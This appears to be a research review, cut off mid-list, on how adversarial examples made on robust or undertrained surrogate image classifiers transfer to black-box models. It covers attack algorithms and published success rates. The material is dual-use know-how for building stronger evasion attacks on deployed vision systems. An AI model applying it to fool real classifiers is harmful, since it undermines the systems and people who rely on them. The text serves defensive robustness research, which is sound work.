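# Transferability of adversarial examples from robust surrogate models to black-box systems

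## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and black-box targets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual case is a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly before the change and incorrectly after it, though a person can hardly tell the two versions apart. Many adversarial examples also fool models other than the one used to compute them, a property called transferability. An attacker can therefore compute an adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose weights are available, and use it against a target model whose weights are hidden. Some papers call the surrogate the "source" model and the target the "destination" or "victim" model.

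The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made against it. Researchers have released many adversarially trained models that anyone can download, so an attacker can use one as the surrogate. Published experiments give conflicting results on whether this is a good choice.

### Definition and perturbation budget

Take a classifier f, an image x and its correct label y, and suppose that f labels x correctly. The image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. An adversarial example is an image x + δ that satisfies

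f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

with every number in x + δ still between 0 and 1. The change δ is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the rules of a test allow. These conditions describe an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks one wrong label t, the target class, and needs f(x + δ) = t.

The definition makes sense only if ε is small enough that y is still the correct label for the altered image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any image into uniform grey.

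Most papers measure ‖δ‖ with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. Under an l-infinity budget of 4/255, the attacker may change each value in the image by at most four of the 255 steps in an 8-bit picture. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An l2 budget limits the overall size of the perturbation, which the attacker may concentrate in a few pixels or spread thinly over all of them.

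Perturbation sizes in the l∞ and l2 norms are easy to confuse. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If every value changes by 4/255, the l2 norm of the perturbation is √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1. If every value changes by 16/255, the l2 norm is about 24.3. "Slightly robust" models, which have proved unusually useful as surrogates, may be trained to resist l2 changes of only 0.1. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size moves each value by about a fifteenth of one 8-bit step. The 0.1 is a robustness parameter, meaning the size of perturbation used in the model's adversarial training, and it does not limit the attack. A researcher can use a surrogate with a robustness parameter of 0.1 to compute a perturbation with an l∞ budget of 16/255.

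In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why changes of a few steps per value can matter. Suppose the model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who increases each input with a positive weight by ε and decreases each input with a negative weight by ε raises the sum by εmn. No input changes by more than ε, but the effect on the output grows with the number of inputs, and an image has very many. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

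### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the gradients that give the direction in which to change the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights or gradients. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) divide the black-box case by whether the attacker can probe the target. An attacker who can probe it can run a query-based attack, which submits altered versions of an image and uses the model's outputs, either scores for every class or only the winning label, to improve the perturbation.

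A transfer attack does not use the target's answers to queries. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) set a strict condition in *Defense That Attacks*, where the attacker has full access to one or more surrogates and sends the target no queries while making the example. The target receives only the finished image, and only once.

Some studies report the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the attack achieves its aim. Others report the target model's accuracy on the perturbed images, in which case a lower figure means stronger transfer.

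### Projected gradient descent

Most of the perturbations in this literature come from one algorithm or a relative of it. Its ancestor is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss (a number that measures how wrong the answer is) with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every colour value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the one large step with many small ones:

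1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the permitted region: where a value has drifted more than ε from the original, reset it to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

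In symbols, with Π for the projection and L for the loss of a model with weights θ, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

That version uses an l-infinity budget. Under an l2 budget, the step follows the gradient rather than its sign, and the projection shrinks the perturbation to length ε if it has grown longer. The name projected gradient descent (PGD) is slightly awkward because the attack increases the loss, which is equivalent to descending on the negative loss. Kurakin and colleagues add that the name was already used for a general optimisation method, and that the attack differs from the older basic iterative method, also called I-FGSM, only in its random start. The name is also used loosely. Awad and colleagues, for example, apply it to a version that starts from the clean image.

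An attack that is nearly perfect on its own surrogate can transfer poorly. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made perturbations with a budget of 16/255 on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and counted a success whenever a model's prediction differed from the true label. I-FGSM succeeded on 99.6% of the images against ResNet-50 itself, but on only 36.5% against VGG-16, another standard classifier. The single-step method succeeded on only 49.2% against ResNet-50 but on 54.6% against VGG-16. Optimising harder against ResNet-50 had evidently fitted the perturbation to that model's peculiarities.

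Much of the work on transfer tries to remedy this. Momentum carries a decaying sum of earlier gradients into each step, which steadies the search direction; in the same test it raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%. Random input transformations alter the image before each gradient calculation, so the perturbation has to work on many variants of the image. With an ensemble of surrogates, the attacker has to find a perturbation that fools several models at once, which makes it more likely to fool another. These remedies all change the attack. Another option is to change the surrogate by replacing a standard model, one trained without any adversarial defence, with a robust one.

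### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defence as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation trains the model to reduce its loss on the perturbed inputs. Here ε is the robustness parameter. In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current model and updates the weights using the perturbed images instead of the clean ones. PGD then starts afresh on the next batch, against the updated weights.

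Training against PGD might not make a model robust, because PGD may stop at a local maximum of the loss, and the model would then be trained against a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their loss values were almost the same. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence is experimental and does not rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss.

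Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the inner attack used in training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained against the single-step method kept 95.1% accuracy under single-step attack but 0.0% under PGD, because it had learned to defeat only the attack it was trained on. The same network trained against PGD with a robustness parameter of 8/255 kept 45.8% under a 20-step white-box attack of that size, compared with 3.5% for the same network with standard training. PGD training also lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

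Defences claimed to be robust have often failed against better attacks, and two tools are now commonly used to test them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines three white-box attacks and one query-based attack and has no settings for the tester to choose. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard and model library that ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed perturbation budgets, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in that CIFAR-10 category and 30 in the ImageNet one. The library is meant to help research on defences, but attackers can also use any model in it as a surrogate.

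### The discovery of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described both adversarial examples and their transfer between networks. They found that the smallest perturbation that fools one network can also fool another trained on different data, though they had expected it to be specific to the first network's training. In one experiment, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Minimal perturbations made on a network from the first half raised the error of a network of the same design trained on the second half only to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the enlarged size.

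Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first explanation of transfer. If a network behaves almost linearly, the effect of a perturbation depends on its direction rather than the exact point it reaches. Any direction that broadly agrees with the gradient will work, and networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one tends to cause them in another. If this is right, models should also agree on the wrong answer. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified examples made for the deep network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A third, strongly non-linear type of model agreed with the deep network in only 54.3% of such cases, so linearity accounts for a good part of transfer but not all of it.

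Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) were the first to use transferability against remote services, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They uploaded MNIST digits to MetaMind, whose online service automatically trained a classifier and returned only labels. They then trained a surrogate on synthetic images labelled by that classifier. The surrogate was only 81.20% accurate on clean digits, yet the MetaMind classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on it. Comparable attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google caused misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. The MetaMind result required changes of 0.3 of the pixel range, far larger than those in later work on photographs, although people could still read the digits.

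These were not pure transfer attacks as defined above, because the target's answers had been used to train the surrogate. They also were not attacks on a company's own product, since Papernot and colleagues had created the remote models under their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that the Google service they used was meant for models trained on the user's data, whereas Google Cloud Vision comes already trained on Google's data.

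### A surrogate that is harder to fool

Experiments by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 gave an early hint that robust surrogates might produce more transferable adversarial examples. Of the six models they compared, a linear classifier with a very heavy penalty on large weights needed the largest average change before it failed, 0.14. Its adversarial examples caused error rates of 34.4% to 76.2% in the other five models, while those from a small neural network that needed a change of only 0.058 caused error rates of 2% to 28.9%. But each perturbation was as large as its source model required, so the linear classifier's examples also had the largest perturbations, and this alone might explain why they transferred better.

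Experiments comparing standard and robust surrogates at equal perturbation budgets have produced conflicting results. Mądry and colleagues made PGD examples at 8/255 on one wide CIFAR-10 network and tested them on another. A standard target had 0.0% accuracy on examples from a standard surrogate and 79.7% on examples from a robust one. The robust surrogate was more effective against a robust target, which had 64.2% accuracy on its examples and 86.0% on those from the standard surrogate. Croce and colleagues likewise found that examples made on robust networks transfer poorly to non-robust ones. Awad and colleagues used a different attack on ImageNet at 16/255 and found robust surrogates more effective against both kinds of target. Standard targets had 26.58% accuracy on examples from robust surrogates and 32.88% on those from standard surrogates, while robust targets had 13.16% and 48.09%,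 respectively.

It is not obvious whether perturbations made on a robust surrogate fool more models than those made on a standard one, or fewer. A perturbation that fools a well-defended model might be expected to fool a weaker one easily. But a robust model may no longer rely on the patterns that make standard models fragile, in which case its gradients would not help an attacker find them.

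## How transfer varies with the robustness of the surrogate

The comparisons so far each include a standard surrogate and an adversarially trained one, but none of intermediate robustness. The best surrogates for transfer attacks are only slightly robust.

The idea that perturbations made on robust models should transfer better first appeared in a small experiment in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suspected that robust models respond to patterns that other models share. They trained a series of ResNet50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different l2 robustness parameters, ran plain PGD on each, and tested the resulting images on standard classifiers of other designs. The l2 budget was 2, or about nine 8-bit steps per colour value if spread evenly. Untargeted attacks transferred slightly better from surrogates with a robustness parameter of up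 to 1/8, with the best results near 1/16, and less well beyond that. Targeted attacks improved far more, mostly failing from a standard surrogate but succeeding much more often from one with a parameter of 1/16. A second experiment, with smaller networks and 64-by-64-pixel photographs of nine kinds of animal, gave similar results.

### The ImageNet experiment

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) then moved to full-size photographs in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, using ten ResNet50 networks that another group had trained on ImageNet and released. The networks' l2 robustness parameters were 0 (a standard model), 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5.

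Springer and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. They assigned each image a random wrong class as its target, using every class as a target exactly once. On each surrogate, they ran 300 steps of an iterative attack with an l∞ budget of 16/255. The attack used momentum and random input transformations, and blurred the gradient at each step. They counted an attack as successful when the target model assigned the image to its target class.

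Their main results use the logit loss, which pushes up the target class's logit, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to that logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the target class's probability. Once the surrogate's p is close to 1, the gradient almost vanishes and the attack stalls, even if another model would still give the target class a low probability. With the logit loss, this gradient stays the same however confident the surrogate becomes.

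The twelve target models were eight convolutional networks, which analyse an image with small local filters, three transformer classifiers, which can relate distant parts of an image, and CLIP. CLIP is also a transformer, but it learned from images paired with short descriptions instead of ImageNet labels. It classifies an image by finding the class name whose encoding is closest to the image's. The table gives the percentage of images that four of these models assigned to the target class at each value of the surrogate's robustness parameter.

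| Target model | 0 (standard) | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception (convolutional) | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 |
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Attack success against all eight convolutional networks peaked at a robustness parameter of about 0.1. The gain over the standard surrogate was only 6 points for DenseNet121, where that surrogate already succeeded on 77.9% of images, but 49 points for ResNet50V2, where success rose from 15.3% to 64.5%. ResNet50V2 has a similar design to the surrogate, yet adversarial examples from the standard ResNet50 transferred worse to it than to any of the other seven networks, so the similarity evidently did not help.

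At a robustness parameter of 1, success against all eight target models had dropped again. It was 67.0% against DenseNet121 and 58.3% against NASNetLarge, lower than the 77.9% and 60.3% achieved with the standard surrogate. Success continued to fall at 3 and 5. An attacker who tried only a strongly robust ResNet50 might therefore conclude that robustness hurts transfer.

The choice of surrogate also mattered more than the choice of loss. On all ten target models that Springer and colleagues tabulate, the older cross-entropy loss with the 0.1 surrogate did better than the logit loss with the standard surrogate (54.0% against 45.9% on Xception, for example).

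The best level of surrogate robustness depends on the attack as well as on the target. With cross-entropy loss, six of the eight convolutional targets were easier to fool from the surrogate with a robustness parameter of 1 than from the one with 0.1. On VGG16, success rose from 59.4% to 69.3%, whereas it fell with the logit loss. One possible reason is that a more robust surrogate is harder to push to near-certainty, so cross-entropy provides a useful gradient for longer, but Springer and colleagues did not test this.

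### Why success rises and then falls

Springer and colleagues explain the curve by differences in the image patterns that models use. A standard network responds to many faint patterns that help it classify images but that a tiny perturbation can erase or imitate. Two standard networks may use different patterns, so a perturbation that fools one ResNet50 by imitating patterns peculiar to it may do nothing to another network.

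Adversarial training with perturbations of l2 norm 0.1 makes the faintest patterns unreliable, so the surrogate learns not to use them. An attack on this surrogate has to alter more robust patterns, many of which standard targets also use. With further adversarial training, the surrogate stops responding to some patterns that standard targets still depend on. Perturbations made on that surrogate don't change those patterns, so they transfer less successfully.

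In support, they report that the target models' internal responses to perturbed images were also most similar to the surrogate's at intermediate levels of robustness. But transfer would also rise and then fall if slight robustness smooths the surrogate's loss while stronger robustness turns its gradients away from those of other models, so the curve alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

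It is less clear why the peak comes later for transformers and CLIP. Springer and colleagues did not isolate a cause, but their results suggest one. The standard ResNet50 almost never fooled ViT or CLIP in the targeted test, so the faint patterns it uses probably matter little to those models. If so, a surrogate that loses more of these patterns remains about as effective against a transformer, while its attacks concentrate further on patterns that both kinds of model use. The same loss weakens attacks on another convolutional network, which shares some of the discarded patterns. The evidence for a later peak is weak for ViT, where the success rate differed by less than three points between robustness parameters of 0.1 and 1, but stronger for CLIP, where the rate more than doubled.

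### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack only has to weaken the evidence for the correct class, and the target model may then predict a different wrong class from the surrogate. A targeted attack has to create evidence for one particular class, and it transfers only if both models treat the same patterns as evidence for that class. A surrogate that shares more patterns with its target models should therefore help targeted attacks more than untargeted ones.

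Untargeted attacks also have less room to improve than targeted ones. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) measured both on CIFAR-10, counting an untargeted attack as transferred when both models classify the clean image correctly and the altered one incorrectly. At a budget of 16/255, replacing a standard surrogate with an adversarially trained one raised untargeted success against a ResNet50 target from 92.8% to 96.9%, and targeted success from 55.7% to 77.4%. At 8/255, untargeted success had about 20 points left to gain but rose by only 8, from 79.9% to 87.8%, while targeted success rose by 21, from 39.4% to 60.7%. The limited room therefore explains only part of the difference. At 4/255, the two gains were much closer, at 5 and 7 points.

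Springer and colleagues measured untargeted transfer on ImageNet less directly, by reusing the examples from their targeted test and counting any misclassification as a success, even when the target model had also misclassified the clean image. Slight robustness in the surrogate improved transfer to every convolutional network by this measure too. But a targeted attack is not the best way to cause an error of any kind, so these results may understate how well an untargeted attack could transfer from either kind of surrogate.

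### Adversarially trained targets

Springer and colleagues also tested the same examples on robust targets, ImageNet classifiers with an l2 robustness parameter of 3. Examples from the standard surrogate did not transfer, and success kept rising as the surrogate became more robust. This fits their explanation, because a robust target does not use the faint patterns that a standard surrogate relies on, and the surrogates most similar to it are also robust.

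The robust targets resisted the standard surrogate's examples because the perturbations altered the wrong patterns. The perturbations were large enough to fool these targets, since at a budget of 16/255 their l2 norm could be eight times the size that the targets had been trained to resist.

The best surrogate depends on the target's training as well as its architecture. The best robustness parameter for the surrogate was 0.1 against standard convolutional networks, higher against CLIP, and higher still against adversarially trained classifiers.

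### Limits of the experiment

All the surrogates were ResNet50 networks. Springer and colleagues lacked the resources to train many robust ImageNet classifiers, so they used released ones. There was one network at each robustness level, so they could not measure how much two networks trained in the same way would differ as surrogates. They repeated many of the tests on CIFAR-10, again with ResNet50 surrogates, and found the same pattern in a weaker form.

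The budget of 16/255 is four times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses to rank ImageNet defences. An untargeted attack with a budget this large may cause errors just by degrading the image. This is less of a concern for the targeted results, because general damage would rarely make a model predict the one class in a thousand that the attacker had picked. The curve may look different at smaller budgets, where strongly robust surrogates in particular often do badly.

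The targets were models available in 2021. They did not include Swin, a transformer that processes an image in shifting windows, or ConvNeXt, a convolutional network redesigned to resemble transformers. Both are now common in robustness tests.

### Undertrained surrogates

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, found that an ordinary model can be made a better surrogate without adversarial training, by stopping its training early. They trained five kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs (passes through the data) and saved the weights along the way. They made untargeted adversarial examples on the saved versions, with an l∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), and tested them on separately trained models.

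In a test with two ResNet18 networks, the most effective versions of the surrogate were from epochs 20 to 40, well before it performed best on clean images. A momentum-based attack using the best intermediate version of ResNet18 reduced a DenseNet121 target's accuracy to 2.2%, compared with 15.9% using the fully trained version. For a GoogLeNet target, the figures were 5.6% and 26.6%. Miller and Vosoughi chose the best epoch after seeing the results, which tends to overstate a method's benefit. But for all but one of their attacks, the same epoch was best across target models, so choosing it afterward probably explains little of the gain.

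On ImageNet, the benefit of early stopping was smaller and less consistent. Stopping a DenseNet121 surrogate's training early lowered a ResNet18 target's accuracy under attack from 17.1% to 5.3%. With the roles reversed, the target's accuracy fell only from 15.1% to 12.6%. MobileNetV2 was an exception, since it was about equally effective as a surrogate whether undertrained or fully trained.

Undertraining and slight adversarial training both leave the surrogate somewhat worse at its original task, and both work best in moderation. This is because a network that has barely begun to train has learned too few of the features its target models use, while a strongly robust network has discarded too many of them. Miller and Vosoughi attribute the benefit to a less sharply curved loss and to gradients more similar to those of other models.

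Miller and Vosoughi also found that early stopping gave no advantage when the surrogate and target were both robust ResNet18 networks. This may be because late training mainly adds fragile patterns specific to one network, and adversarial training prevents a model from relying on such patterns at any stage. The gains from early stopping and slight robustness cannot be compared using these experiments, since they included only untargeted attacks and slight robustness helped most in targeted ones.

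More recent methods retrain the surrogate specifically for attack. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues compared 27 methods that alter the surrogate or the way gradients pass through it, using untargeted attacks at 16/255. The best, Distribution Relevant Attack, fine-tunes a ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class. Its success rate averaged 86.4% over thirteen models and defences (including the original ResNet-50), with 75.3% against ViT and 86.4% against Swin. But Meta-Transfer Attack, which also trains a special surrogate, averaged only 47.0%.

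### Later tests of the curve

Later work provides stronger support for the rise in transfer at low robustness than for the exact position of the peak. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here measures transfer to newer architectures across the full range of surrogate robustness.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* is the fullest replication. It varied the robustness parameter of ResNet18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 surrogates on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. On both datasets, transfer success rose and then fell as the parameter increased. The best value differed between the datasets and between perturbation budgets, just as it differed between loss functions in the results of Springer and colleagues. No single level of robustness seems to be best for transfer in general.

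*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial test with Swin as a target. It compares targeted examples made at 16/255 with the logit loss on a standard ResNet50 and on one with a robustness parameter of 0.01, a tenth of the level that Springer and colleagues found best. With the robust surrogate, success rose from 13.4% to 23.2% against Swin, from 9.1% to 26.1% against Inception-v3 and from 70.0% to 78.6% against DenseNet121, but fell from 61.9% to 55.9% against VGG16. This fall conflicts with the 2021 curve, on which VGG16 was among the targets that gained most. Zeng and colleagues state that the target classes were random only for the standard surrogate, so the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable.

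If the results are comparable, they also show that a robust surrogate helps less when the attack is better. Averaged over the four targets, the slightly robust ResNet50 added 7.4 points with the plain logit attack. With a stronger attack that mixes in features from other images during optimisation, it added 4.0 points, from 60.9% to 64.9%. When Zeng and colleagues combined that attack with their own method, which is meant to put the target class in many parts of the image at once, the robust surrogate added only 1.4 points. Better attacks and better surrogates may partly solve the same problem, which is that the perturbation fits one model too closely.

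Experiments by Awad and colleagues make the restriction to ResNet50 surrogates look less serious. They used standard and adversarially trained versions of DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and a small vision transformer as surrogates. The robust versions produced more transferable untargeted examples, both within the convolutional and transformer families and between them in either direction. But they tested only two versions of each surrogate, so their results cannot show the level of robustness at which transfer peaks.

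Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the largest difference, in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They ran untargeted PGD at 16/255 on 500 images that all the compared models had classified correctly. Examples from a standard ResNet-50 fooled standard ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B targets only 6.2% of the time on average. Examples from an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled standard ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B targets 78.5% of the time on average. This average includes a rate of 95.6% against the standard Swin-B.

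This cannot be attributed to robustness alone, because the two surrogates also differ in architecture. A standard ConvNeXt-B surrogate reached 95.5%, although with a stronger attack. The researchers treat the result as a warning that untargeted success at large budgets may reflect damage to the image. In their targeted test at the same budget, PGD on the standard ResNet-50 never succeeded against the other three architectures, and the best of seven attacks averaged only 11.7%. The weakness of standard surrogates that Springer and colleagues observed in 2021 thus persists against newer targets.

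One result in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) appears to contradict the curve. The paper ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and finds no significant relation between that accuracy and how well adversarial examples made on the models transfer. The correlation coefficients were between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack.

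A correlation coefficient measures a straight-line trend, though, and can be close to zero when success first rises and then falls. All the models in the ranking had some defence, probably a strong one. A model trained for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 has learned to resist perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 1.7, more than 25 times the robustness parameter at which Springer and colleagues found the peak on that dataset. Differences among strongly robust models are therefore weak evidence of how transfer changes between a standard model and a slightly robust one.

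## Features shared by robust models, other models and people

To explain why slightly robust surrogates succeed, Springer and colleagues assume that models share some image patterns but not others. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) supplied the definitions and the main evidence for this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes an image and returns a number. One feature might measure how furry the object in the image is. For simplicity they assume two classes, with labels y of −1 and +1, and scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

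E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over all images and their labels. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after the most damaging perturbation that the budget allows:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

Useful features that fail this test are non-robust. They help a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse what they indicate. The definition depends on ε, so a feature may be robust to perturbations with an l2 norm of 0.1 but not to those with a norm of 3.

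Standard training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use any useful feature it finds, whether or not it is robust. Adversarial training penalises features that the attacker can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect exactly for a simple problem in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. The best classifier for ordinary data weights each direction by the distance between the class averages divided by the variance s in that direction. A direction in which the classes barely differ can therefore still receive a large weight, provided the variance is tiny. Such a direction is a non-robust feature, because a small push along it carries a point from one class to the other. Adversarial training acts as if the variance were

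s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where 1/λ starts at zero and grows with the robustness parameter. If 1/λ is 0.1, a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137, which cuts the weight of that direction by a factor of almost 14. A variance of 1 becomes only 1.19, which cuts the weight by 16%. In this simple problem, slight adversarial training removes most of the classifier's reliance on its most fragile features and hardly affects the rest.

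### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The best-known evidence that non-robust features exist in real photographs comes from a training experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Take a training image and choose a wrong class for it, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. Perturb the image slightly until a standard network labels it "cat".
3. Store the perturbed image with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on the stored images, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

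To a person, the stored images look mislabelled. Yet when Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% by chance and 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, they gave all the images of one class the same wrong label, so that the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong class. The new network still classified 43.7% of test images correctly. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also distinguish the classes in real photographs, because the new network would have learned nothing about real cats from mere quirks of the network used in step 2.

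Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar data are likely to find similar non-robust features. They trained networks of five designs on the relabelled images. Perturbations made on the original ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images. Five designs are a small sample, but experiments with perturbations that do not transfer support the same conclusion. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with random labels, using perturbations designed to fool one network but not others of the same design. A network trained on these images reached 11.3% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 62.0% in their repeat of the original experiment.

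Crawford and colleagues measured how common "adversarial bugs" are, their term for adversarial examples that do not depend on shared features. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting weights, then measured how much the perturbation changed the four networks' average output. If the change was less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean images from the two classes, the perturbation had altered little that the other networks use. On a standard ResNet50, the change was this small for 39.6% of successful adversarial examples at a budget of 3/255, but for only 0.2% at 8/255. On an adversarially trained ResNet50, the share was 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255.

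An attacker needs a larger budget to alter the features of a robust network than those of a standard one. Crawford and colleagues estimate that the average change needed per colour value is about 3/255 for a standard network and 13/255 for an adversarially trained one. With a budget of 4/255 or 8/255, an attack on a strongly robust surrogate may therefore find only weaknesses specific to that network. This could be one reason such surrogates often do badly at small budgets.

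In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether non-robust features are features in the ordinary sense. They argue that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. This objection matters less for transfer, which requires only that two classifiers respond to the same pattern.

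The patterns that two standard networks share depend partly on their design. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured untargeted transfer in both directions between 69 ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 8/255. Of 13 design components, the basic architecture (convolutional network, transformer or another type) had the greatest influence on transfer.

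### Why a robust surrogate can share more features

Slightly robust surrogates are more effective than standard ones. If transfer depends on shared non-robust features, they should be less effective, because they have lost some of those features.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer and colleagues propose that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, meaning both respond to parts of the same visible pattern. A robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog, and a non-robust feature to the texture of its nose. A small perturbation can easily alter this texture, but the texture indicates a dog because dogs have noses. The alternative is that non-robust features respond to accidental regularities in the dataset, unrelated to what people recognise as a dog.

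Entanglement would resolve the puzzle. One standard network may use a dog's nose and another its fur, but an attack on a slightly robust network has to alter a larger part of the dog, including details that many standard networks use. The surrogate uses fewer features but shares more of them with other models.

To test for entanglement, Springer and colleagues needed a classifier that used only non-robust features and test images that contained only robust ones. They made both with methods from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained the classifier on relabelled images, and they rebuilt the test images from a robust network's representations. A network's representation of an image is the output of its last hidden layer, which the final layer uses to choose a class. The rebuilding method starts from an unrelated photograph and adjusts the pixels until its representation matches that of the original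 image. If robust and non-robust features were independent, the classifier should do no better than chance on the rebuilt images.

On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, a classifier trained with random wrong labels scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on images rebuilt from robust networks. Random labels may leave a slight correlation between robust features and the assigned classes, so Springer and colleagues also ran a stricter test in which each class always receives the same wrong label. In this test, any reliance on robust features should push accuracy below chance, but the classifier scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. On a nine-class set of ImageNet photographs, where chance is 11.1%, the stricter test gave accuracies of 21.8% to 24.4%. Some of the features are evidently entangled, but the stricter CIFAR-10 result is too close to chance to show much about how many.

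The rebuilt images may also contain more than robust features. Crawford and colleagues trained a standard network on some of them and attacked it at 8/255. Its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful perturbations also changed the outputs of other networks trained on the same images, so they altered non-robust features that the networks shared. Crawford and colleagues consider this further evidence of entanglement, because robust features can be built out of many non-robust ones. The rebuilding process may also add fragile patterns of its own, in which case the test by Springer and colleagues would overstate the connection.

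In the result most relevant to transfer, a standard ResNet50 correctly classified 58.3% of the CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from another standard ResNet50. It correctly classified 79.9% of those rebuilt from a ResNet50 with a robustness parameter of 1/16, and 56.3% when the parameter was 1. The standard network therefore shared more usable features with a slightly robust network than with another standard network of the same design.

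### The representation-matching test

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer and colleagues tested whether the same overlap exists between networks of different designs. A targeted attack might succeed by changing one or two especially vulnerable features that both models happen to use. To find out whether many features transfer, they attacked the surrogate's whole representation instead of its choice of class:

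1. Choose an image x to imitate and an unrelated starting image from another class.
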